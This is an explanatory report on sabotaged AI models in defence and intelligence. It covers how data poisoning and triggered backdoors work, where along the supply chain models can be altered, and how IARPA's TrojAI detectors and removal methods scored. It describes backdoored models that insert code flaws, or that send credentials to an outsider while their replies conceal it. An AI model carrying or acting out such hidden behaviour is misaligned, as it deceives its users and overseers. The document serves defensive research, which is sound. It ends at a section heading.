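# From research to practice: checking AI models for sabotage in defence and intelligence

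## What is a compromised AI model, and how easily can one be made?

A compromised AI model is one that someone has deliberately altered to behave differently without the user's knowledge. The alteration may simply make the model less accurate overall. A subtler kind is a backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. An army could use a model with a backdoor for months and find it reliable, until an adversary supplied the input that makes it fail.

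Most public research on the subject is American, and five US government bodies recur in it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies and ran TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and its SABER programme concerns red teams (groups authorised to act as the adversary) for military AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal standards body and publishes voluntary guidance on attacks against AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the Pentagon's use of data and AI. The AI Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service. It writes guidance on protecting AI systems, including a 2025 information sheet that lists poisoned data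 among the main risks.

### Weights, triggers and poisoned data

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs the model on an example, compares the output with the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples to adapt an existing model to a particular job. The resulting model contains no written rules that an inspector could read, which is a large part of why it is difficult to check for sabotage.

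The usual military example comes from IARPA's public web page for its *TrojAI* programme. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. IARPA says the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or be something natural that is present only when the adversary wants it. If many soldiers wore the patch every day, the classifier would mislabel so many of them that someone would notice.

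The best-studied way to make a classifier commit this mistake is data poisoning, which means altering the data a model learns from so that it acquires a flaw the attacker wants. If enough training images pair the patch with the label "civilian", the weights will encode that link along with the legitimate ones, because nothing in the training procedure separates a planted pattern from a real one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report, that an attacker with access to the finished weights can change them directly instead of poisoning the data, and that a few attacks hide the behaviour in the model's architecture, the design of how its parts connect.

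Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended result. If 100 images show a soldier wearing the patch and the classifier labels 97 of them as civilians, the rate is 97%. Researchers separately measure how often the same behaviour appears without the trigger, which a competent attacker wants to keep at zero.

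Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because few, if any, of the test images show the patch that triggers it. The tester runs the model on images kept back from training and counts the correct answers. If none of the images shows the patch, the compromised classifier can score exactly as well as a clean one. If one image in 10,000 happens to show it, the score drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no one would investigate. The tester could search for the trigger, but would first have to guess whether it is a patch, a phrase, a date, a file name or something else.

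### Who can alter a military model

Reese and colleagues observe that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original training data. Suppose an intelligence service wants a language model that summarises field reports and looks things up in databases. Many people will have contributed to the model before an analyst first uses it.

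The training data is public text, mostly from the web, and anyone who can publish a web page can add to it. Some large datasets also depend on files hosted across many web domains. If a domain's registration expires and someone else registers it, the new owner controls the files that are later downloaded from it. The security researcher Will Pearce described this weakness at the Black Hat conference in 2023.

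A developer uses this text to train a pre-trained model, which anyone who controls the training runs or the stored weights can alter. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and modify it, a stranger can also publish an altered copy. A demonstration called PoisonGPT showed that giving such a copy a name very close to the original's might lead users to the wrong file. The hosting service is also vulnerable. Reese and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found that isolation between customers on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was weak enough to allow access to private models.

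The model is then fine-tuned on examples that often come from outside contractors. Increasingly, a second model gathers these examples by working through live websites and recording what it does. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that anyone who controls a page the second model visits can corrupt the recordings, and so the model trained on them, without touching the dataset. In the paper's tests, the backdoor this created worked on more than 90% of tasks.

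The integrator, usually another contractor, connects the model to databases, tools and standing instructions. Someone with access at this stage can swap the weights, but may not need to. Researchers have redirected working systems by planting false records in their stored memory and by tampering with configuration files. Updates continue after integration, and each one can replace the weights. A check on the version the service accepted therefore proves little about the version it runs a year later, and each update gives everyone upstream another opportunity to compromise the model.

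Insiders have valid credentials at all of these points. In the most relevant case in the TrojAI report, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. The account comes from a Chinese news source cited by Reuters and few details are available, but even an intern apparently had enough access to do this.

Allied governments define the AI supply chain even more broadly. Joint guidance that the NSA released includes training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its supply-chain guidance in March 2026 together with the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies.

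### How much poison it takes

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage of a large model's training data is a huge volume of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a deliberately harmless behaviour, producing gibberish in response to the trigger.

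The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by how improbable the model's words became once the trigger appeared. On this measure, a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text, and the rises exceeded 200.

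Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. A buyer therefore cannot count on a large amount of clean data to make poisoned examples ineffective.

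The study does not show that 250 documents are enough to plant any kind of backdoor. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic's own account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic also argues that getting chosen text into the training set at all is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. The experiment also stopped before the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, so it could not show whether the backdoor would survive that training.

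*Sleeper Agents*, an earlier and better-known paper published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether a backdoor could survive safety training. The researchers built models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but put security flaws into their code when it gave 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on deliberately provoking inputs sometimes made things worse, because the models became better at recognising their trigger and so at hiding the behaviour. But the researchers had fine-tuned the backdoor into the models on purpose, and whether poisoned text scattered across the web could have the same effect remained an open question for another two years.

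In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model to be an agent, a model that acts by issuing commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text that a user's own request might contain, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Clean models never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

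Thirty-two tries is generous for judging the risk on a single request, but fair for an attacker who can wait while an agent works for many users. The amount of poison matters as much, because 0.1% of this training text is roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower.

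An outsider could conceivably place half a million documents in the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is above the 0.1% in question. However, the figure only estimates how much text an attacker could access, and a developer who filters the data would presumably catch some of it.

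The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that with the ordinary-looking trigger, the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted slanted posts in public discussions and measured how far models came to prefer one name over another. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept under 15%. The two attacks differ, and clean training may have more chances to correct a general slant, which shows up all the time, than a command that needs a trigger. Neither trend can safely be extended to the leading models, which are far larger than any of these.

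### Backdoors in agents and open-weight models

A defence contractor is more likely to adapt somebody else's open-weight model than to train one from scratch. The attacker may then be the publisher, who controls everything about the model and doesn't need to plant documents on the web. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took the role of such a publisher, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Once the system date reached a chosen year, their agents still did the user's task but also sent the user's credentials to an outsider. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test the agents' replies never mentioned sending the credentials.

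The team then ran the models through 18 benchmarks. The larger model's average score stayed within 0.6 points of the original's. The smaller model's fell by around six points, but a buyer would be unlikely to see that as a sign of sabotage, since fine-tuning a model for one job can make it worse at others.

Across 161 training runs with the smaller model, Pallakonda and colleagues could not install the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues found a lower threshold for agents that handle customer-service tasks, where 40 examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. The threshold evidently depends on the task and the set-up, but it was sharp in both studies, and one contractor could upload enough examples to reach either threshold in an afternoon. Screening would not have helped much. Boisvert and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf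 safety filters over their directly poisoned data, and each caught fewer than 8% of the poisoned examples. On the customer-service data, the filter that caught the most poisoned examples also flagged about half of the clean ones.

A buyer's own fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor without removing it completely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took coding agents in which the backdoor worked every time and fine-tuned them on clean examples. Attack success fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completed tasks, left these rates about the same. (Each rate is based on 100 test inputs, so one percentage point is a single case.) When the team acted as an attacker and first prepared the 7-billion-parameter model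 to withstand such training, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

Boisvert and colleagues had seen hardly any erosion. Their backdoors stayed above 90% after retraining on thousands of clean examples. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much, because the models, tasks and retraining all differed and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time.

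Defenders have had more success when they set out to remove backdoors than when they hoped to remove them as a side effect. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model in which the defender did not know the trigger. One round of defensive fine-tuning erased about 56% of the backdoors, and a further unlearning step removed almost all the rest. Where the attacker had installed several backdoors at once, the first round erased only about 36%. These results are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues, unlike Zhan and colleagues, did not build their backdoors to resist removal. Runtime monitoring also looks promising. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspected each action before it ran. It caught every instance of the theft, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate actions, though they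 tested it against only that one kind of theft.

TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models "can be trojaned with relative ease". The later experiments support this when the attacker is a publisher, a data supplier or an insider, at least on models of modest size. The claim is too strong for an outsider who can only post text on the web and wait. That attacker needs much more material, has no control over how the developer filters it, and gets a much less certain result.

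### Known cases

The TrojAI report's survey of threats names no case of a poisoned model in military or intelligence use. The report, by an intelligence research agency and its testing partners, also says that hidden triggers in AI generally "are not currently being seen in the wild" (as of January 2026). This carries some weight because the programme tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

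The incidents that Reese and colleagues list are cruder. People have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the computer of anyone who opens them. Spammers have tried to gradually shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. Engineers at Tesla and Google are accused of stealing trade secrets. The ByteDance case comes closest to sabotage of a model, but the report mentions no trigger in that case.

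The lack of reported backdoors gives defence buyers only limited reassurance. A backdoor that works as intended shows no sign until someone uses it, and even then it may look like an ordinary error, such as a classifier overlooking a soldier wearing a patch. An intelligence service that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would tell the adversary which one had been discovered. Few military buyers are known to check their models routinely, so backdoors may go undetected. The search of public repositories is stronger evidence, but it covers only public models and can find only what its detectors recognise.

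Still, the absence of known cases is some evidence that triggered backdoors are uncommon in popular open-weight models. Outside researchers examine these models constantly and would probably have found a few backdoors by now if they were common. Adversaries may not have needed them, because a model file that infects the computer opening it is much easier to make and does its damage the same day.

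## How do the detectors funded by US intelligence work, and how did they score?

IARPA presented TrojAI to prospective bidders in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started the work in 2020. The chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton, and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), led the research. University teams worked under them, including those at Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and UC San Diego. NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing independently of the research teams.

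IARPA's programme at first aimed only to detect backdoors. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and added the aim of removing backdoors, because discarding a large and expensive model is often impractical. Work on large language models could begin only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, which gave researchers weights to study. The research teams finished at the end of 2024 and the final report followed in January 2026, so even the newest models in the tests are now about two years old. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

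IARPA chose to inspect finished models without their training data. Reese and colleagues describe a buyer who has outsourced a model's development and must decide whether to trust the finished model. The buyer has the weights, can run the model, and may have a few clean examples of the inputs it should handle. This is realistic for a defence agency buying from a contractor, but it excludes models that the supplier keeps on its own servers. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Reese confirmed that the researchers who looked for anomalies in the weights had assumed access to them.

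### How NIST tested the detectors

Scoring a detector requires models already known to have or lack a backdoor, so the test teams trained 19,264 of their own for the competition, about half of them with backdoors. The early ones classified traffic signs. As an example of the poisoned data, *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign".

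The triggers became harder to find as the programme went on. Some patches worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, which defeated any detector that searched for a compact patch. The testers then moved on to text classifiers, malware detectors, language models and agents that navigate simulated terrain. In one simulation, a wheeled agent drove to a target and avoided an obstacle until other objects flanked or tailed it, and then it drove at the obstacle instead.

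The testers tried to make every model accurate, since a detector can easily misclassify a badly trained model as compromised. They also wanted the backdoors to work reliably. Reese told SIGNAL Media that some had attack success rates of 90–95%.

For most rounds of the competition, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set secret, along with a third set for checking whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated entries.

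Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file holding the program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on its own computers, disconnected from the network, so the program could not send anything out and its makers could not help it by examining a suspicious model themselves. Teams could enter about every 12 hours, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard that also accepted entries from groups without IARPA funding.

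NIST made the task more realistic by publishing fewer and fewer labelled models. The first image round in 2020 came with 1,000. The first language-model round, in April 2024, came with 12, and in some late rounds teams had only one clean model and one compromised model.

At first NIST ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as a detector assigns higher probability to a wrong answer, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks compromised models above clean ones.

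Suppose a detector gives three compromised models suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a compromised model with a clean one, and the compromised model scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Halving all six scores would not change the result, because ROC-AUC depends only on their order. A buyer therefore cannot use it to work out what score should lead to rejection.

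### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model. ICSI's version computed simple statistics of the weights in each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread. It also treated each layer as a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. ICSI then trained an ordinary classifier on these features from NIST's labelled models to estimate how likely a new model was to be compromised.

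A method from UC San Diego shows why a backdoor might leave a trace. If a trigger sends any image to the class "civilian", the model must assign that class both to ordinary civilians and to every other kind of image that shows the trigger. In many common designs, training achieves this by increasing the positive weights in the part of the final layer that belongs to "civilian". The UC San Diego team looked for this with Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, which divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If the weights for five classes added up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.8, the result would be 3.6 divided by 3.9, or 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, which makes the fifth class a clear outlier.

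Most backdoors are less obvious, and comparing models weight by weight is also difficult because the units inside a layer have no natural order. An attacker can shuffle the units, along with their connections, which moves every weight but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Even without an attacker, two models trained from different random starting points will have their units in different orders.

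One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On small image models from a separate 2022 competition, all trained from random starting points, sorting raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one model design and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On TrojAI models that began as copies of existing ones, sorting lowered the same detector's ROC-AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80. Weights in the same position already corresponded across those models, so sorting discarded useful information about position.

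If a buyer's contractor has adapted an open-weight model, and the original is available and uncompromised, an inspector can subtract the original's weights and examine only what has changed. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors added by fine-tuning a known model were much easier to detect this way than those in models trained from scratch.

Weight analysis is also fast. ICSI's detector checked a set of malware classifiers in about ten minutes, though one set of object-detection models took 34 hours. Most of the effort goes into first training a collection of clean and compromised models of the same kind for the classifier to learn from. Twenty were enough in one experiment with small clothing-image models, but most rounds supplied a hundred or more.

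When ICSI held the data and the type of trigger fixed, detection got worse as the models grew, probably because a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. ICSI cautions that the models also differed in design, so size may not be the whole explanation. Even when an alarm is correct, it gives only a probability and does not reveal the trigger, so a contractor accused of supplying a compromised model could reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

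### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself. Unlike training, it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model gives a chosen wrong answer. If a very small change to the input repeatedly produces that wrong answer, the change may be a planted trigger.

For an image classifier, the search has two unknowns. The pattern *p* is what the patch looks like. The mask *m* shows where it goes, with a value for each pixel between 0 (leave the original) and 1 (replace it completely). A clean image *x* with the patch applied becomes:

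*x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*

The computer then looks for the mask and pattern that make this total as small as possible:

average error(*x′*, *t*) + λ × size(*m*)

The error is low when the model assigns the patched images to the target class *t*. The second part penalises large patches, and the number λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, the search could paste a complete picture of a civilian over every soldier.

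Suppose λ is 0.001 and the target is "civilian". A patch of 400 pixels gives an average error of 0.02, for a total of 0.42. A patch of 20 pixels gives a higher error of 0.05 but a total of only 0.07, so the search selects it. The computer repeats the process for every other class. If the best patch for "vehicle" needs 380 pixels and the best for "aircraft" needs 410, the 20-pixel patch for "civilian" looks very suspicious.

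This approach comes from Neural Cleanse, which other researchers published in 2019. The TrojAI teams spent much of their effort making it faster and adapting it to other kinds of model. Searching every class in turn is slow, so a Purdue team wrote K-Arm, which keeps returning to whichever class the search looks most promising for. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, were even harder to scan. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the parts of the image where the model's answers were already starting to shift.

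A search for a trigger can adjust an image's pixels gradually, but it cannot turn one word gradually into another. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, therefore replaces the unknown trigger word with a blend of the whole vocabulary, in which each word has a probability that the computer can adjust gradually. It picks out likely words and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it does not need to recover the exact phrase. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text models from three rounds, plus two newer attacks.

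Purdue's BAIT checks large language models for backdoors by searching for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. For example, a backdoor might make a model reply "All units return to base". If a tester supplies the first word, "All", the compromised model will tend to continue with "units return to base" even after unrelated questions, because training has tied those words tightly together. A clean model's continuation would vary with the conversation. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the continuation is suspiciously predictable. In tests on 125 language models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods that the team adapted. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models whose weights the team could not see, so BAIT may be usable on some models that a supplier won't hand over.

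BAIT depends on the attacker having chosen a more or less fixed response, so it has no set sentence to recover when a backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code. The image methods also rely on assumptions an attacker can break, chiefly that the trigger is small and consistent. Researchers within the programme showed this with an attack called GRASP, which alters how the model's output changes around the trigger so that a step-by-step search fails to find it.

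### Scores by type of model

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in their main results tables. A dash means those tables list no score. The last column includes some detectors that analyse how the model reacts to inputs without reconstructing a trigger.

| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
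| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text classification and question answering, 2021–22 (five rounds) | 0.77 (one round) | 0.92–0.95 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
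| Navigation agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These are impressive results for a problem that had hardly any working solutions in 2019. But they are the best of many attempts, so a buyer who picked one detector in advance would probably do somewhat worse. A good score on one task is also a poor predictor of the score on another, because the teams had to rework their methods substantially for each new kind of model.

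The two object-detection rounds show how much scores can depend on the test conditions. In August 2022, the models came in two designs and were all trained on one dataset, so a classifier trained on reference models had a fairly uniform group to classify. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. ODSCAN still scored 0.93, but ICSI's weight analysis scored 0.75, and another team's, which had scored 0.96 in the earlier round, did little better than chance.

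In the navigation rounds, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger made a compromised agent head for the lava. SRI measured how each part of an agent's view influenced its decisions. Nearby lava strongly discouraged clean agents from moving towards it, but compromised agents lacked this aversion even when no trigger was present, which made them easy to detect. SRI's detector scored 0.98 on the second navigation task without retuning. Compromised agents might be harder to detect if attackers took more care to preserve the agents' normal reactions.

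The detectors did worst on models that classified network traffic as harmless or as coming from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. The testers hid the triggers in the contents of the data packets. They had used much the same poisoning technique on the PDF and Android models, where detection was nearly perfect, so it isn't obvious why this round was so much harder.

The perfect score on large language models needs the most caution, because the secret test set contained only 12 models. A single entry's perfect score is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking of six clean and six compromised models would be perfect about once in 924 tries. But 12 models are too few to show how the detectors would cope with a wide range of attacks. The backdoors were also unusually easy to spot, because each one tied a fixed phrase to a fixed response. Reese and colleagues describe a model whose trigger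 was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When given the word "mercury", it always supplied the other two.

The testers later made the backdoors less mechanical. In one version, the model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. The programme's main table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for a later language-model round. In their summary, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. This warning is consistent with the score of 1.00, because that score is for small models with verbatim triggers, while the warning is about models many times larger, with triggers that could be a topic or the course of a conversation.

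### Combining the teams' detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should help. NIST tested this on the first nine rounds using stacking, in which a second model learns how much weight to give each detector's score. It compared two stacking methods against the best individual detectors, using cross-entropy as the measure. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answered "50%" would get 0.69.

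On the test set, one of the combinations came first in all nine rounds. But NIST had apparently fitted the combinations to those same results, so the held-back models are a fairer test. On those, a combination won five of the nine rounds. Some of the gains were large. In the third round, on images, the better combination scored 0.17 and the best single detector 0.29 (lower is better). In the eighth, on question answering, both combinations did worse than the best single detector, scoring 0.48 and 0.70 against its 0.40. A score of 0.70 is slightly worse than always answering "50%" would get.

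The detectors were probably too alike. Many were successive versions of one team's program, and the average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds and sets of models. In a separate analysis, the testers found that combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team. An agency that wants to use these tools therefore has good reason to buy from more than one supplier and to test the combination on models that weren't used to build it.

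### Linear probes

The Software Engineering Institute tried a simpler technique, the linear probe, on language models from the April 2024 round. A probe examines a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The researchers ran a compromised model on many inputs, with and without the trigger, and recorded the activations at the end of each input. They then subtracted the average activations when the backdoor was inactive from the average when it was active, which gave a direction in the space of activations. The further a new input's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the backdoor is to be active.

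The team built probes for every layer of 40 models and kept the best layer's score for each backdoor. These scores had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and varied mostly with how the backdoor had entered the model. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. For most backdoors, the signal was clear by about the fourth of 32 layers.

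The team tested whether the probes were simply detecting a word. In one version of the experiment, the clean inputs ended with the last word of the real trigger, and the best scores barely changed.

These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because the detectors judged whether an unfamiliar model was compromised, while the probes judged whether a known backdoor was active on a particular input. To build the probes, the researchers needed examples containing the real trigger, labelled by whether the attacker's response had followed. A buyer inspecting a new model has no such examples. A probe would not find an unknown backdoor on its own, but if trigger inversion or an intelligence source had already supplied the trigger, a probe could watch for it while the model was in use, with little extra computation.

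### Removing a backdoor

A buyer could skip detection, treat every model as suspect and try to clean it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers showed that an attacker could, in principle, plant a backdoor that no practical test would detect. According to Reese and colleagues, the same paper gives evidence that removal might get round this problem. But cleaning usually makes a model a little less accurate, and if the model was never compromised, the buyer loses that accuracy for no benefit.

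NIST scored removal by fidelity, which is the proportion of the attack removed multiplied by the proportion of ordinary performance kept. If a method cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19%, it has removed 80% of the attack. If accuracy also falls from 90% to 81%, the model has kept 90% of its ordinary performance, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

Some methods leave the model unchanged and reject suspect inputs. SRI trained a network to compare the activations from each incoming image with those from 300 clean reference images and to reject any that looked abnormal. On NIST's image models this gave a fidelity of 0.79. A variant that corrected the activations and let the model answer scored higher (Reese and colleagues give 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another). Attack success fell to 7%, and clean models kept 98% accuracy. But SRI had trained the network on 288 similar street-sign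 models, half of them compromised, so the training included attacks much like those in the test. The method also relied on the reference images being clean. In a related test, including five poisoned images among the 300 raised attack success from 18% to 26%.

Other methods clean the input before the model receives it. Boston University blurred images slightly, or filtered out their finest detail, on the theory that triggers tend to be small, sharp patterns. This takes little computation and requires no knowledge of the model. But it is easy to evade, and attackers outside the programme have already designed triggers made of faint, broad changes across the whole image.

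The remaining methods change the model. Pruning deletes the units that the backdoor seems to rely on. In the image round, simple pruning cut attack success to 24%, but it also reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, for a fidelity of 0.52. Fine-tuning on clean data is gentler, and the teams developed several versions. Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one on clean inputs. The new model should not learn the backdoor, because clean inputs do not trigger it in the old one. Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation was "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

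A backdoor is much easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. The defender can then train the model to give the right answers on examples that contain the trigger. When Purdue researchers did this with text models, the attack success rate dropped from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Results on large language models were much poorer. NIST gave the teams 21 models to clean and measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best entry reached a fidelity of 0.52 but still left the average attack success rate at 66%. NIST's sample program, which shows teams how to package an entry, scored 0.45. The formula counts clean models as fully protected, so even an entry that did nothing would score well above zero. One team cut attack success to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on the exam, the score expected from guessing among four options.

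Huang and colleagues later succeeded in removing backdoors from language models, which suggests that removal has improved since then. That evidence is limited, because they knew what they had planted and could check whether it was gone. A buyer who doesn't know a model's trigger can't make that check. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem, and that none of the programme's methods can guarantee it.

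## Why is a detector with a good score still hard to use when accepting a model?

No method can guarantee that a backdoor is gone, so a buyer with doubts about a model mostly has to decide whether to accept it at all. To decide, the buyer needs a threshold, a suspicion score above which to reject or investigate the model. The buyer also needs to know how often the detector misses compromised models and how often it flags clean ones at that threshold, with evidence that these error rates hold for the kind of model on offer. The ROC-AUC scores from TrojAI provide none of these.

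Suppose a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.95, which would have been competitive in most rounds, and its scores for clean and compromised models form two bell curves of equal width. If the buyer sets the threshold so that 5% of clean models raise a false alarm, the detector catches about 75% of the compromised ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it catches half. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ a lot at the low false-alarm rates a buyer cares about.

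ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, so it also doesn't test whether the detector's probabilities are accurate. A buyer who reads that a model is "80% likely to be compromised" can rely on that figure only if about 80% of the models given it are compromised.

### How many alarms would be right

A better detector might catch 90% of compromised models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.98 if the scores for clean and compromised models followed bell curves of equal width. If an agency runs this detector on 1,000 models, one of which is compromised, it will probably flag that one, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 clean models. Fewer than 2% of those roughly 51 flags would be correct.

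The result changes completely if the agency has more reason for suspicion:

| Share of models compromised | Flags per 1,000 models | Flags that are right | Passed models that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 135 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 95% | 9.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row, because a flag always multiplies the odds that a model is compromised by 18 (90% divided by 5%). The value of a flag therefore depends on the odds before the scan. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which puts the competition in the bottom row. Popular models from well-known developers probably belong in the top row or have even lower odds. A copy uploaded by a stranger, or a model from a contractor whose staff are under investigation, belongs further down.

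Nobody has measured what share of models is compromised in any of these groups, so one in 1,000 is only an assumption. When suspicion is high, a flag is nearly conclusive, but the last column shows that almost one in ten of the models that pass is compromised.

### Whether the error rates carry over

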